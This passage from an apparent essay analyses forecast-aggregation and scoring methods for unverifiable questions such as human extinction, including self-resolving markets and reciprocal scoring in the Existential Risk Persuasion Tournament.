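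Pivoting needs honest forecasts. If forecasters herd, their forecasts match their predictions of other people's forecasts, and the gap that would have revealed their evidence disappears.

Minimal pivoting also works badly for probabilities near zero. If forecasters give an event an average probability of 3% and expect the others to average 8%, it gives −2%. In an experiment with biased coins, Palley and Soll found that the method helped most when a coin's true chance of landing heads was near one half, and less when it was near 0 or 1.

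### Weighting people by the gap

The gap can also determine how much weight each person gets. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) weights each forecast by its distance from the forecaster's prediction of the average. In the paper's model, this distance is proportional to how far the forecaster's private evidence moved her from the probability everyone started with, so the best-informed people tend to get the most weight.

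They tested this on 500 school science statements, such as "Omnivores only eat meat", with 459 people on Mechanical Turk. They used the same formula to move the results of their method, a simple average and minimal pivoting away from 50%. On a scale where 100 is perfect, their method then scored 6 points more than the average and 3 more than minimal pivoting. It beat the average by about 9 points on the hardest statements, but its lead on the easiest was too small to rule out chance. They found no significant difference between the methods on forecasts of college basketball games, and they suggest that the group contained no experts.

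Weighting forecasters by the gap between their own forecast and the average they expect from others favors people who disagree with their idea of the crowd, who may be experts or cranks. Suppose 19 forecasters give extinction a 1% chance and expect the others to average 2%, while one says 50% and expects 3%. The simple average is 3.5%. Weighting by the gap gives the last forecaster 47 times as much weight as each of the others, and the combined forecast is 36%.

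Two further methods use the pattern of predictions to detect shared evidence. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023) chooses weights according to how well the weighted group predicts its members' answers. Cem Peker's "surprising overshoot" method compares the share of forecasts above the average forecast with the share of predictions about others' forecasts above that same average. In the pandemic example, about half of the forecasts would be above 300 million but far fewer of the predictions would be, which suggests that shared evidence is holding the average down.

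### Finding the starting point

Moving an average forecast further from 50% is common, but it assumes that people started at 50%. If they started lower, it can push the average in the wrong direction. Peker and Wilkening (2022) address this problem in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*.

Suppose 60% of forecasters give an event a 1% chance and expect the others to average 3%, while 40% give it an 11% chance and expect the others to average 5%. The average forecast is 5%. A straight line through the two groups' answers shows that a forecaster who said 3.5% would also expect the others to average 3.5%. In Peker and Wilkening's model, everyone started from that probability. The average forecast is higher, so the forecasters' private evidence suggests the event is more likely than that. Peker and Wilkening's formula, with an adjustment as strong as the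 one described under reciprocal scoring, raises the 5% to 7.1%, whereas the ordinary adjustment lowers it to 0.3%.

They report that their method was better calibrated than rival methods on 910 tasks, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often statements were true. But the tasks were statements about science, state capitals, art prices and past football drafts, and all of them already had answers.

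In an unusually large comparison, *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026) had 129 research teams submit ways of combining forecasts in four domains over six months, and say the results call into question how predictable such methods are. Success on a few data sets is therefore weak evidence that any of these methods will work on a new kind of question.

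### When people misjudge one another

All these methods depend on people having a good idea of what others think. The table shows what the surprisingly popular method does in the two-world example when people lack this knowledge. The percentages are the average predicted share of "high" answers, which the organiser compares with the actual share of 40% in the dangerous world and 10% in the safe one.

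| How people predict | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 27%, picks "high" | 23%, picks "low" |
| Considering only the world they think likelier | 22%, picks "high" | 13%, picks "low" |
| Overestimating support for their own answer by 20 points | 23%, picks "high" | 7%, picks "high" |
| Overestimating "high" by 15 points | 42%, picks "low" | 38%, picks "low" |
| Always guessing 50% | 50%, picks "low" | 50%, picks "low" |

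Prelec and colleagues show that the shortcut in the second row is harmless, and that guessing 50% only moves the result towards the majority's answer. The other two errors are more serious, because they make the method give the same answer in both worlds. People often overestimate support for their own view, and forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included questions about human extinction, also misjudged one another's views.

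The method has less room for error when the alarming view is rare. If 6% of people have high evidence in the dangerous world and 2% in the safe one, the correct average prediction is about 4% in both. An error of just over two percentage points in that average can produce the wrong answer, and someone who rounds 4% up to 10% is off by six.

### Why extinction fits badly

Some respondents know the capital of Pennsylvania, but whether humanity will be extinct by 2100 may depend on events that have not happened yet, and today's evidence may look the same in either future. Suppose 20% of people would predict extinction in either case. Respondents who know this expect a share of 20%, so the method picks extinction if the actual share happens to be 21% and survival if it happens to be 19%.

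Asking for a yes or no also loses the number that policy-makers want. An organiser could ask whether the risk of human extinction is at least 5%, and the proof would still hold if people voted yes whenever their probability passed that threshold. But if "yes" were surprisingly popular, the proof would imply that humanity will go extinct, not that the risk is at least 5%.

The version based on probabilities gives the same absurd result. In the example with forecasts of 1% and 11%, the average forecast was 5%, higher than the 3.8% people predicted on average, so the method's answer would be that the event will happen. The model assumes that a large enough crowd collectively has enough evidence to settle the question. For extinction, a surprisingly high average shows at most that people have more worrying evidence than their colleagues realise. That could justify raising the estimate a little,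 but the model gives no way to calculate by how much.

The method is better suited to narrower questions that a forecast of extinction might depend on, such as whether any laboratory has already made a particular virus spread more easily. A few people may know the answer and know that others do not. They could vote yes and predict few yes votes without revealing how the work was done. To persuade another team's median forecaster, they would have to reveal it.

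## Settling questions by later forecasts or by occasional checks

The surprisingly popular method combines answers that people give separately. In a prediction market, people instead bet on an event one after another, and everyone can see the current price, which serves as the group's forecast. An ordinary market pays out once the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market that pays earlier forecasters according to the last forecast, so the outcome need not be known.

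### A market that ends at random

Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees every earlier report, adds her own evidence, states a probability and leaves. After each report the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows whether her report will be the last. When it ends, the last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns a score for moving the group's forecast closer to the final one. If she changed it from *s* to *r* and the final forecast is *q*, her score is

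*q* ln(*r* / *s*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *r*) / (1 − *s*)).

A forecaster who raises the market's forecast from 2% to 4% earns 0.015 points if the final forecast is 5%, and loses 0.006 if it is 2%. This is the logarithmic score with the final forecast in place of the outcome, so her best report is the final forecast she expects. The organiser can also run the scheme as ordinary trading, with a contract that pays five cents if the final forecast is 5%, instead of a dollar if the event happens.

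To score about 40 people and pay ten a flat fee, the organiser ends the market with probability 1 in 50 after each report. The market then has an 18% chance of ending within ten reports, in which case everyone gets the flat fee.

### Why the last forecast can stand in for the truth

If Ines gives an event a 30% chance, someone who knows everything she knows and more may give a higher or lower figure, but she must expect that figure to average 30%. If she expected 35%, she would already have reason to believe 35%. Predicting a better-informed forecaster's forecast is therefore the same as reporting her own belief, provided that he learns what she knows. In this market he can work out her evidence from her report.

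This also lets her mislead him. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the forecast stands at 50%, and the first forecaster's evidence will lead her to either 49% or 99%. The second and last forecaster has very weak evidence. If her evidence leads her to 49% and she reports that, she earns almost nothing. If she reports 99% instead, he believes her, the market ends at about 99%, and she earns 0.64 points. Hiding her report from him would not help, because she would then move her forecast towards the common prior, as people do under output agreement.

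Each forecaster should be followed by many others who have evidence of their own, so that their evidence outweighs any false report she makes. The last few forecasters have too few people after them for this to work, so they receive a flat fee.

The proof assumes that forecasters share a common prior, are rational, care only about their expected score and take part once. Different evidence must lead to different probabilities, and each forecaster's evidence must be at least slightly informative but not overwhelming. The pieces of evidence must also be independent of one another given the true answer. *Collective Revelation* (Goel, Reeves and Pennock, 2009) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Alice and Bob each see two of three coins, and each honestly reports one head and one tail. Nobody can tell from these reports whether the three coins show two heads or two tails.

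The number of later forecasters needed depends mainly on how informative each person's evidence is. In the earlier example, where 60% of people see high evidence in the dangerous world and 20% do in the safe one, 23 later forecasters are enough to guarantee honesty under the formula. If those shares were 25% and 20%, it would take about 3,200.

With enough later forecasters, anyone who lies while everyone else is honest earns strictly less than by being honest. To calculate how many are enough, the organiser must know the distance between the conclusions that a forecaster's evidence might support. Without knowing this, she can still limit the expected gain from lying to any small amount she chooses, but she cannot remove it entirely.

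Everyone repeating one number is an equilibrium here too, but only the first person can earn anything from it, because nobody after her moves the forecast. If the market opens at 50% and everyone plans to say 1%, she earns 0.64 points for moving it to 1%. An organiser asking about extinction should therefore open the market at the best-known published estimate.

Srinivasan and colleagues also considered scoring each person against a forecast a fixed number of places later, which would pay people sooner. But forecasters could then alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited amounts. Scoring everyone against one final forecast caps the total payout, but gives the last forecaster a lot of power. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) points out that only the random ending stops the last forecaster from exploiting this power, and that the market would be hard to open to anyone who wants to join. Someone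 with many accounts could bet with some of them and hope to set the final forecast with another.

### A price with no anchor

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, explain the main objection to these markets. In an ordinary market, an informed trader who disagrees with everyone else can wait for the outcome to prove her right, and she earns more the further off the price was. In a self-resolving market, the price may never be corrected, so she has to bet on where other traders will leave it, as in Keynes's beauty contest. Lehmann calls a simple market of this kind a bubble without a fundamental value.

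Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams reply with what they call the *face value hypothesis*. Traders need something to coordinate on, and the question itself is the only thing they can be sure everyone has in mind, so they will come to answer it honestly. The two add that share prices are never finally settled either, yet traders follow how companies perform. The comparison is imperfect, because a share can pay dividends and a self-resolving contract pays only its own closing price.

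Srinivasan and colleagues rely instead on the new evidence that later forecasters bring. An extinction question is a hard test for both answers. Suppose the market's published estimate is 1%, and Ines has evidence that leads her to 10%. If she reports 10%, she earns 0.14 points if the market ends there and loses 0.07 if later forecasters move it back to 1%. If she thinks the market is twice as likely to return to 1% as to end at 10%, she expects a final forecast of 4%, so 4% is her best report. The face value hypothesis is weaker here because everyone has the published number in mind as well as the question.

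New evidence would be a sound anchor if there were enough of it. In the model, a long enough series of independent clues reveals the answer, so the final forecast ends up near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 will not get that close to certainty, because the events that determine the outcome may not have happened yet.

When later forecasters have no fresh evidence, a forecaster can score higher by misleading them. Suppose the market stands at 1%, and Ines's evidence could move her to 5% or to 0.5%. If later forecasters believe her report, she earns 0.041 points for saying 5% and 0.0015 for saying 0.5%, whichever her evidence supports. She therefore scores best by always saying 5%. Forecasters who realise this will discount alarming reports, including honest ones.

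The payments are also small when forecasts are near 0%. Research that raises an honest forecast from 1% to 2% earns an expected 0.004 points. To cover $100 of work, the organiser would have to pay about $25,000 per point, and could owe the group nearly $120,000 if the final forecast came out close to 100%. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the approximate version of their guarantee can behave badly very close to 0% or 100%, but say there is little need for forecasts when the starting probability is so extreme. That is reasonable for most questions, but for extinction the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters a great deal.

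One variant, proposed in *Collective intelligence in science* (2026), is a play-money market with a chat where traders can explain their evidence. Forecasters could judge an alarming claim by the reasons given for it instead of simply trusting the number. A lottery decides the winners, and the "yes" side wins with a probability equal to the final price. The supporting data come from a conventional market, so they do not show how traders would behave in this one.

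### Experiments with self-resolving markets

The experiments so far have tested simpler markets, most of which pay every trader according to the closing price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams ran the smallest, with six people. In each of ten rounds they split the group at random into an ordinary market of three and a self-resolving market of three. Traders estimated the share of black balls in a virtual urn. They received a random draw every minute, and the market closed at an unannounced time between one and two minutes after the fifth draw.

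The average squared error was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones. The difference comes from a single round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% for an urn with 28% black balls. Without that round, the errors are 0.013 and 0.014. The researchers say 20 markets are too few for statistical conclusions. Only one urn had a very low share of black balls, 1%, and both markets overestimated it, closing at 22% and 23%.

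Afterwards, four of the six participants could explain the difference between the markets. One said there seemed to be nothing to do but bet on the draws and assume that others were doing the same. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing the closing price as the market's judgement in light of the draws.

Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, repeated the comparison in a larger randomised trial and found the two kinds of market practically equal in accuracy. Prolific participants traded with play money for about ten minutes, and the most successful trader won a small bonus. Lehmann reports that very few passed the comprehension check, and any who did not understand how the markets differed had no reason to behave differently in them.

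*Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012) compared an ordinary market with three whose payouts did not depend on outcomes. One paid the final price when the market closed at a random time, another paid the final price at a fixed closing time, and the third paid the average price weighted by trading volume. All three did slightly worse than the ordinary market. But the four groups had only 78 participants in total, and Lehmann notes that the three alternatives did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. The ordinary market was also barely distinguishable from guessing, so the traders may have known little that any market could collect.

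Forsell et al. (2019), in *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study*, asked researchers to bet on whether 24 psychology findings would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly. According to Lehmann, the repeat experiments took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid traders according to the final market prices, and nobody objected. When they placed their bets, the traders expected to be paid by the results, so their accuracy is not evidence of how well self-resolving markets predict. That nobody objected suggests only that people find such a settlement fair.

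The urn experiments tested the idea where it was most likely to work, because traders had a steady supply of fresh, independent evidence and no published estimate to copy. None of the experiments tested deliberate manipulation, which Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams fear could quickly destroy a convention of honest betting. As a cheap next step, Lehmann suggests setting up self-resolving questions on existing play-money sites to see whether experienced traders exploit them.

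### Checking a few answers

Sometimes an organiser can find out the truth, but only at great expense. Lehmann gives the example of asking people whether each of ten studies would replicate when there is money to repeat only one. If the organiser picks that study at random and applies a proper scoring rule to it, each person does best by answering honestly on all ten, whatever anyone else does. The incentive to put effort into each question is ten times weaker, so the prize has to be ten times larger to make up for this.

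Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that using peer prediction for the unchecked answers, in order to reduce the number of checks, usually makes things worse. They study students who grade one another's essays, with teaching assistants who can re-mark a few.

In an invented example, half of the essays are good, and a student who reads carefully judges 80% of essays correctly. On a checked essay she earns a point for matching the teaching assistant, minus the half point she could expect by chance. Careful reading therefore earns 0.3 points on average and guessing earns nothing. If reading takes effort worth 0.03 points, the organiser needs to check only 10% of the essays and can pay a flat fee for the rest.

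Now suppose students earn points for agreeing with each other on the unchecked essays, again minus the rate expected by chance. Careful readers agree 68% of the time and earn 0.18. Students who all pass essays with titles in the first half of the alphabet agree every time and earn 0.5. The organiser must check more than 56% of the essays for careful reading to pay better overall, because the checks now have to make up for what students can earn by coordinating, as well as for the effort of reading.

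Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under mild conditions, none of the schemes they examined needs fewer checks than a flat fee. They had already used flat pay with checks in a large class for three years and found that it worked. The result doesn't cover the original peer prediction method or the Bayesian truth serum, because they considered only schemes that work for small groups without prior knowledge of the evidence.

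### When the check can never come out "yes"

Random checks cannot keep forecasts of extinction honest, because an organiser can pay forecasters only if extinction doesn't happen. Adding such checks to another scheme weakens that scheme. Suppose Ines believes that the risk of extinction by 2100 is 5% and expects the final forecast to be 5% as well. With 80% probability, the organiser scores her now against the final forecast. Otherwise he waits until 2100 and scores her against the outcome, using the Brier score in both cases. Her best report is about 4%, and it falls further the more often he waits, reaching 2.6% if he waits half of the time.

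Goel and colleagues make a related point about conditional markets, which cancel all bets if some condition is not met. A market on whether there will be a recession if interest rates fall can give a useful forecast even if rates never fall, because traders thought they might. It would not work if everyone knew beforehand that rates would never fall. A forecaster who knows that no one will ever pay her for a correct "yes" is in much the same position as traders in that market.

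An organiser can also mix extinction questions with others that will resolve. This would give people a reason to forecast extinction carefully if they couldn't tell which questions could be checked, as with the ten studies, but anyone can see that the extinction questions can't be. The other questions can still keep people interested and show who is skilled. The 2020 experiment by Mandal and colleagues, described earlier, is flawed and gives only weak evidence that they do more.

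A trusted panel's judgement could replace the outcome, with the organiser choosing a few questions at random and paying experts to study each for months. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly suggest placing trusted forecasters at the end of a market, which gives everyone before them a reason to be honest. But the check in the essay example works because the teaching assistants are right on average. A panel on extinction may not be, and forecasters would then have reason to copy its bias, as under reciprocal scoring.

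Some parts of an extinction forecast can be checked. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 1%, by multiplying a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity by a 10% chance that such a pandemic would go on to kill everyone. Questions about laboratory accidents and smaller outbreaks over the next decade can help show whether she misjudges the first number. Nobody can check the second, and if it should be 1%, her forecast is ten times too high.

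## Reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked experts and superforecasters for the probability of human extinction and used reciprocal scoring for dates too distant to check. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, and Philip Tetlock had applied for funding the year before. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger explains that people kept citing the table of risks in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which gave only Ord's own estimates. He and Tetlock wanted to know what a large group would say if everyone answered the same precisely worded questions.

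### Four stages

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Institute swaps these two figures in some of its posts, but lists 88 superforecasters in its tables.

In the first stage, participants forecast alone. In the second, they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The third stage merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team saw the forecasts of other teams. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, and they wrote more than five million words.

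Every participant had to estimate the chance of each main risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Karger says the definitions took about six months to write. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run.

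### Who predicted whom

Reciprocal scoring covered forecasts for years after 2030, according to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. On those questions, participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The closer their predictions came to the two groups' forecasts, the higher their reciprocal scores. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonus payments for people who both predicted others accurately and wrote persuasive explanations.

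This gave forecasters less reason to herd than the original method did. In the scheme that Karger and colleagues tested in 2020, a forecaster who believed 10% and expected the other team to say 1% had to choose between the two numbers. In the 2022 tournament, she could give 10% as her own forecast and 1% as her prediction of the others' forecast. Her payment did not depend on her own forecast, so it gave her no reason to hide evidence that the others lacked.

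For the same reason, the payment gave participants no direct incentive to make that forecast accurate. They earned more by working out what superforecasters think about engineered pandemics than by working out whether the superforecasters are right. Reading the arguments helps with both tasks, and Karger and Tetlock had hoped that people with strong records would care about the truth anyway. But newspapers and policy-makers quote the medians of the unpaid forecasts.

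The original method also keeps the two teams apart, but participants in the tournament saw their teammates' forecasts from the second stage on and other groups' forecasts from the third. Someone who read the discussion carefully could learn what people believed without judging whether they had good reasons, so a high reciprocal score may partly measure attention to the website.

The organisers could presumably score forecasts for 2030 and earlier against what happened, but forecasters scored that way on extinction do best by saying zero. The median superforecaster gave extinction by AI a one-in-a-million chance by 2030 and a 0.03% chance by 2050, 300 times as high. Most of that increase may reflect a belief that AI will become more dangerous with time. The scoring also encourages a lower figure for 2030, but it is impossible to tell from the medians how much it contributed to the gap.

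### The medians for 2100

The table gives the median forecasts. For a single risk, "experts" means the experts in that field.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
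| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nearly everything, and the gap in percentage points was widest for AI. Karger cites the last row as evidence that the experts were not equally alarmed about everything. The two groups gave almost the same answer where both could start from a historical record, such as how often large asteroids strike.

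The Institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. This suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general. A forecaster who thinks the world is especially fragile would differ from the group on many questions, and so could lose reciprocal points on all of them.

### Few minds changed

Although the organisers paid participants to persuade one another, the working paper *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament. The Institute adds that this was true even of the most active participants.

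Forecasters entered their own forecasts and their predictions of the other group's in separate boxes, which helps to explain why the gap lasted. Under the original scoring, superforecasters at 1% and experts at 6% could each have earned more by moving toward the other group. The two policy teams of 2020 had that incentive and ranked their policies in a similar order. In 2022 forecasters could earn the reward for understanding the other side without changing their own forecasts. The lasting gap therefore suggests that those forecasts were fairly free of herding, which policy-makers should want even if the organisers had hoped for agreement.

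Participants also blamed the format. In comments under the Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime. The same participant described the teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another wanted to set up calls because comment threads were too slow for such complicated subjects. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

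Better conversations did not resolve the disagreement in a follow-up, though. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Karger says they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well, yet barely converged. The groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Karger estimates that the best of these would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

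Both groups in the follow-up thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broad set of disasters caused by AI, including extinction, over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the disagreement is about when the danger comes, so a low estimate of the risk by 2100 does not imply a low estimate of the long-term risk.

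### Good predictors gave lower estimates

People who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every cause considered. This held among both experts and superforecasters. The table shows the size of the difference for AI. "Top fifth" means the people with the highest reciprocal scores in each group, who were 16 superforecasters and only five AI experts.

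| Event caused by AI | All superforecasters | Top fifth | All AI experts | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.46% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Counting only the AI experts with the best reciprocal scores lowers the estimated chance of extinction by 2100 from 3% to 0.24%. Hadshar writes that if reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy in general, which she calls plausible, that would justify giving the lower figures more weight. She also warns that the method is new and that nobody will know for decades whose forecasts were better.

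The argument for her conditional is that predicting people takes good judgement. To predict what a well-informed stranger will conclude, a person has to understand the evidence and the arguments on both sides, and notice when their own view is unusual. In the earlier tests on questions with known answers, people who predicted the crowd well also tended to forecast events well.

The theory behind the Bayesian truth serum supports the same conclusion. In the example with two worlds, the person who better predicts the others' answers also gave the actual world a higher probability. But like any measure based on agreement, this fails if the whole group misreads the evidence.

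### How the result could be built in

If people overestimate how many others share their views, those whose own estimates are far from the group's median will predict it less accurately than those whose estimates happen to be close to it. Reciprocal scores would then reward being near the median. If the most extreme estimates were mostly high, people with high estimates would score worst even if their judgment was just as good.

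The size of this effect depends on how the organiser measures error. Hadshar's summary says only that more accurate predictions earned a higher score, not whether the error was measured in percentage points or as a ratio. That choice alone can create the finding. For example, nine forecasters might believe that the risk is 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 90%. Each assumes that the others agree with her, so she predicts that the group's median will be her own number. The actual median is 1%.

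None of the nine has any skill at predicting other people's estimates. But if the organiser counts errors in percentage points, the five people with the lowest estimates get the five best scores, because an estimate below 1% is off by at most one point, while 3% is off by two and 10% by nine. The median estimate of these five top scorers is 0.1%, a tenth of the group's. If the organiser counts ratios instead, so that 0.1% and 10% are equally wrong, the best five scores go to the estimates from 0.1% to 10%. Their median is 1%, the same as the group's, so high scores are no longer linked to low estimates.

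The tournament reported a top fifth, which in this example would be the one or two people closest to 1%. Luck also affects real predictions, and with enough of it the top fifth would come more or less at random from the five people with little to lose. So scoring in percentage points would still lower the figure, by an amount that depends on how noisy the predictions were.

The published medians allow a rough check. If people only projected their own views and the organisers scored by ratios, the best scorers' own estimates should be close to the medians they were predicting, or between the superforecasters' and the experts'. The AI experts in the top fifth fit this on two questions. Their 3% for catastrophe by 2100 lies between the superforecasters' 2.13% and the experts' 12%, and their 0.08% for extinction by 2050 lies between 0.03% and 1.1%. The other six figures for top scorers in the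 table are below both groups' medians. For extinction by 2100, the top superforecasters' 0.088% is less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

So projection with ratio scoring cannot be the whole explanation. Either the organisers' measure penalised people with very low estimates only lightly, as a measure in percentage points would, or something else distinguishes these people. It could be good judgement, or it could be chance, since one group had 16 people and the other had five. Chance is a particular concern for the experts, because a single person could shift their median a long way.

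### Knowing the superforecasters

The superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than the experts, but Hadshar reports that this was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. A general skill at understanding people should have helped the superforecasters predict both groups. She suggests that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, and may know how their colleagues think.

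That explanation would also apply to the experts. An AI researcher who moves in forecasting circles is likely to know that superforecasters play down long-run risks, and is perhaps more likely to play them down herself. Her high score would then reflect her social contacts.

Plain projection does not fit perfectly here either. If everybody projected to the same extent, experts should have predicted other experts better than superforecasters did, but they did not. This is modest evidence in favor of the superforecasters, who predicted people they disagreed with as well as those people predicted one another. The result may also reflect a difference in effort, because far more experts than superforecasters dropped out.

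The Institute could distinguish between the two readings with the data it already has. A superforecaster who believes 0.1% and correctly predicts that AI experts will say 3% understands other people in a way that projection can't explain, as does an expert who believes 10% and correctly predicts that superforecasters will say 0.38%. If forecasters were scored only on their predictions for the group they disagree with, and the accurate ones still gave lower estimates than others equally far from the median, the skill reading would be much stronger. For now, the scoring could too easily have produced the finding for it to be a reason to prefer 0.24% to 3%.

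### People who worry most about AI

The later journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that projection did happen on the question where the groups were furthest apart. Strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range AI forecasts. Their own forecasts were particularly extreme for the long run, but not for the short run.

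The article suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and feel freer to do so when any embarrassing correction is further in the future. This would help explain why four months of argument didn't change participants' minds, as it should have if they had been reasoning carefully from faint clues.

That may be right, but sceptics escape correction just as easily, so the explanation gives no more reason to distrust a high estimate than a low one. A careful person who thought that dangerous AI would arrive in the 2040s would also give extreme long-run forecasts and ordinary short-run ones. It isn't irrational to treat one's own view as evidence of what others think, as the truth serum assumes people do. But it seems odd that people still overestimated each other's worries after months in which they could read what the others had written. Perhaps they thought their arguments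 had been more persuasive than they were.

### What reviewers criticised

Two reviewers assessed the working paper for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, in *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). The Unjournal later used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write *Deep Analysis*, which compares their suggestions with the journal version. It carries a notice that it is unverified, so its list of criticisms is a guide to the reviews, not a substitute for them.

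According to that list, the reviewers thought that the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, that the paper lacked formal statistical tests, and that its way of combining forecasts was unsuitable. In the comments under the Institute's announcement, one reader noticed that the upper end of the interval for total extinction risk was only two to five times the lower end, which seems narrow for such a question. Another replied that the interval describes how precisely the study estimated the median person's answer. It does not measure how unsure that person was, let alone how far the whole group might be from the truth.

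The reviewers also asked whether showing participants earlier published forecasts might have anchored them. Under reciprocal scoring, such forecasts also act as a public signal. In this design they would mainly affect participants' predictions of what others would say, but people who have just worked out that the group will say 1% may find it harder to give 10% as their own forecast.

Another concern was that only 111 of the 169 people who started completed all four stages. Among experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One commenter argues that joining a long tournament about the end of the world is an unusual choice for an expert, so those who stay may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including high estimates of risk. Dropouts could also distort reciprocal scores, because people who left early had less time to learn what others thought. If those with extreme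 views were more likely to lose patience, dropping out would partly explain the link between high estimates and poor predictions of others' views.

The journal article did address one criticism, about how the participants debated. *Deep Analysis* quotes its admission that letting people see who had said what after the first stage "may have been a mistake", because people change their minds more easily in private. *Deep Analysis* also reports that the article added no new tests and said less about dropouts than the working paper did.

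### Checking the short-run forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain.

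Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to do somewhat better than the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

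The two groups nearly tied overall, but superforecasters were further off on AI and experts on green technology. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. Superforecasters thought there was a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual figure was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

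Superforecasters expected less change in both fields, which helped their accuracy on climate technology and hurt it on AI. The same habit would also lead them to give low estimates of extinction. These results don't show whether it makes those estimates more accurate, though the early evidence suggests it doesn't for AI.

The Institute then compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

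This weakens the argument for trusting the low estimates of people with high reciprocal scores. The argument is that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at forecasting events, and that these people give low estimates. If both relationships were strong, good forecasters of events should give low estimates too. Weak relationships would be compatible with what the Institute found. Suppose skill at predicting others' forecasts had a correlation of 0.3 with short-run accuracy and −0.3 with risk estimates, and nothing else connected accuracy to risk estimates. Accuracy and risk estimates would then have a correlation of about −0.09, which a study of 169 people could not reliably distinguish from zero. But such a weak correlation would justify only a small adjustment to anyone's estimate, much smaller than the twelvefold cut among the AI experts.

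Thirty-eight questions are also a weak basis for ranking people, especially as many were about unlikely events that did not happen, and nearly everyone did well on those. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. It includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Institute plans to use the answers to see whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views on extinction from people who forecast well two years ahead.

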